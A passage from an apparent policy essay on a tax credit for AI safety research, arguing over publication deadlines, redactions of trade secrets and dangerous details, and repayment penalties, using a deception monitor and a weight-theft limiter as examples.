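| 25 percent for work published at once, 20 percent for the rest | $1.5 million | $1 million | $1 million | $3.5 million |

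Requiring immediate publication is too strict. It would deny credit for two useful projects or, worse, lead the company to publish the limiter's design to gain $1.25 million.

Delaying publication makes sense for the monitor, but the delay should be short. In METR's recent measurements, the length of tasks AI agents can handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow more than 20-fold in 18 months, and the monitor might no longer work on the newer agents.

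A summary suits the limiter. The company could report that the limiter made copying the weights take months without slowing its service, and what this cost. Other developers would learn that the idea works, while an intruder would learn very little. But if every project could publish only a summary, companies would also publish just a paragraph about the monitor, which wouldn't be enough for anyone to build one.

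The higher rate for open work is the gentlest option, but it would pay the company an extra $300,000 for basic research that it was going to publish anyway. The extra $250,000 for the monitor might not be enough to persuade the company to publish it.

The best rule would require companies to publish their results in full, but let them briefly delay publishing trade secrets and summarize dangerous details. The company in the example would then get the whole $4 million.

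### Deadlines, redactions and repayment

The rule might read:

A company must list each project on a public register before claiming the credit for it. Within six months after the project ends, the company must publish a report of the results for every measure in the written plan, whether or not the project succeeded. The certifying panel may let the company withhold a trade secret for up to six more months, or withhold details for longer if they would help someone cause a listed harm or defeat a safeguard. The company must always give the panel the complete report.

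The company should submit the complete report and its proposed redactions within four months, which leaves the panel 60 days to decide. If the panel is late, the company can publish the report with its proposed redactions, which stand until the panel decides. Reviewers will probably approve too many redactions, because they would take the blame for a leak but not for an overcautious report. Permission to withhold dangerous details should therefore lapse after two years unless the panel renews it, and the panel should publish how often it grants requests to withhold them.

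Companies should not be allowed to withhold results because an experiment failed. They can post the report directly on the register, since a journal might take more than six months to accept it. If a researcher who costs $500,000 a year spends three weeks writing the report, it costs about $29,000, which is a small expense for a $5 million project. Companies could cover all their projects under $500,000 in one yearly report. Projects that last more than two years should require an interim report, so that a company cannot avoid publishing by never finishing the project.

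If a report is late, the register should notify the company and the IRS automatically. After 60 days, the company would repay a tenth of the project's credit for each further month of delay, with interest. For the deception monitor, that is $125,000 a month until the company publishes or has repaid the full $1.25 million. If the company had to repay the whole credit at once, it would have no financial reason to publish after missing the deadline. A company that knowingly published false results should repay everything immediately.

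The statute should add the repayment to the company's tax for the year the repayment is due. The IRS can normally demand more tax for a year only within three years after the company files that year's return, so a company could otherwise keep the credit from the early years of a long project whose results it never published.
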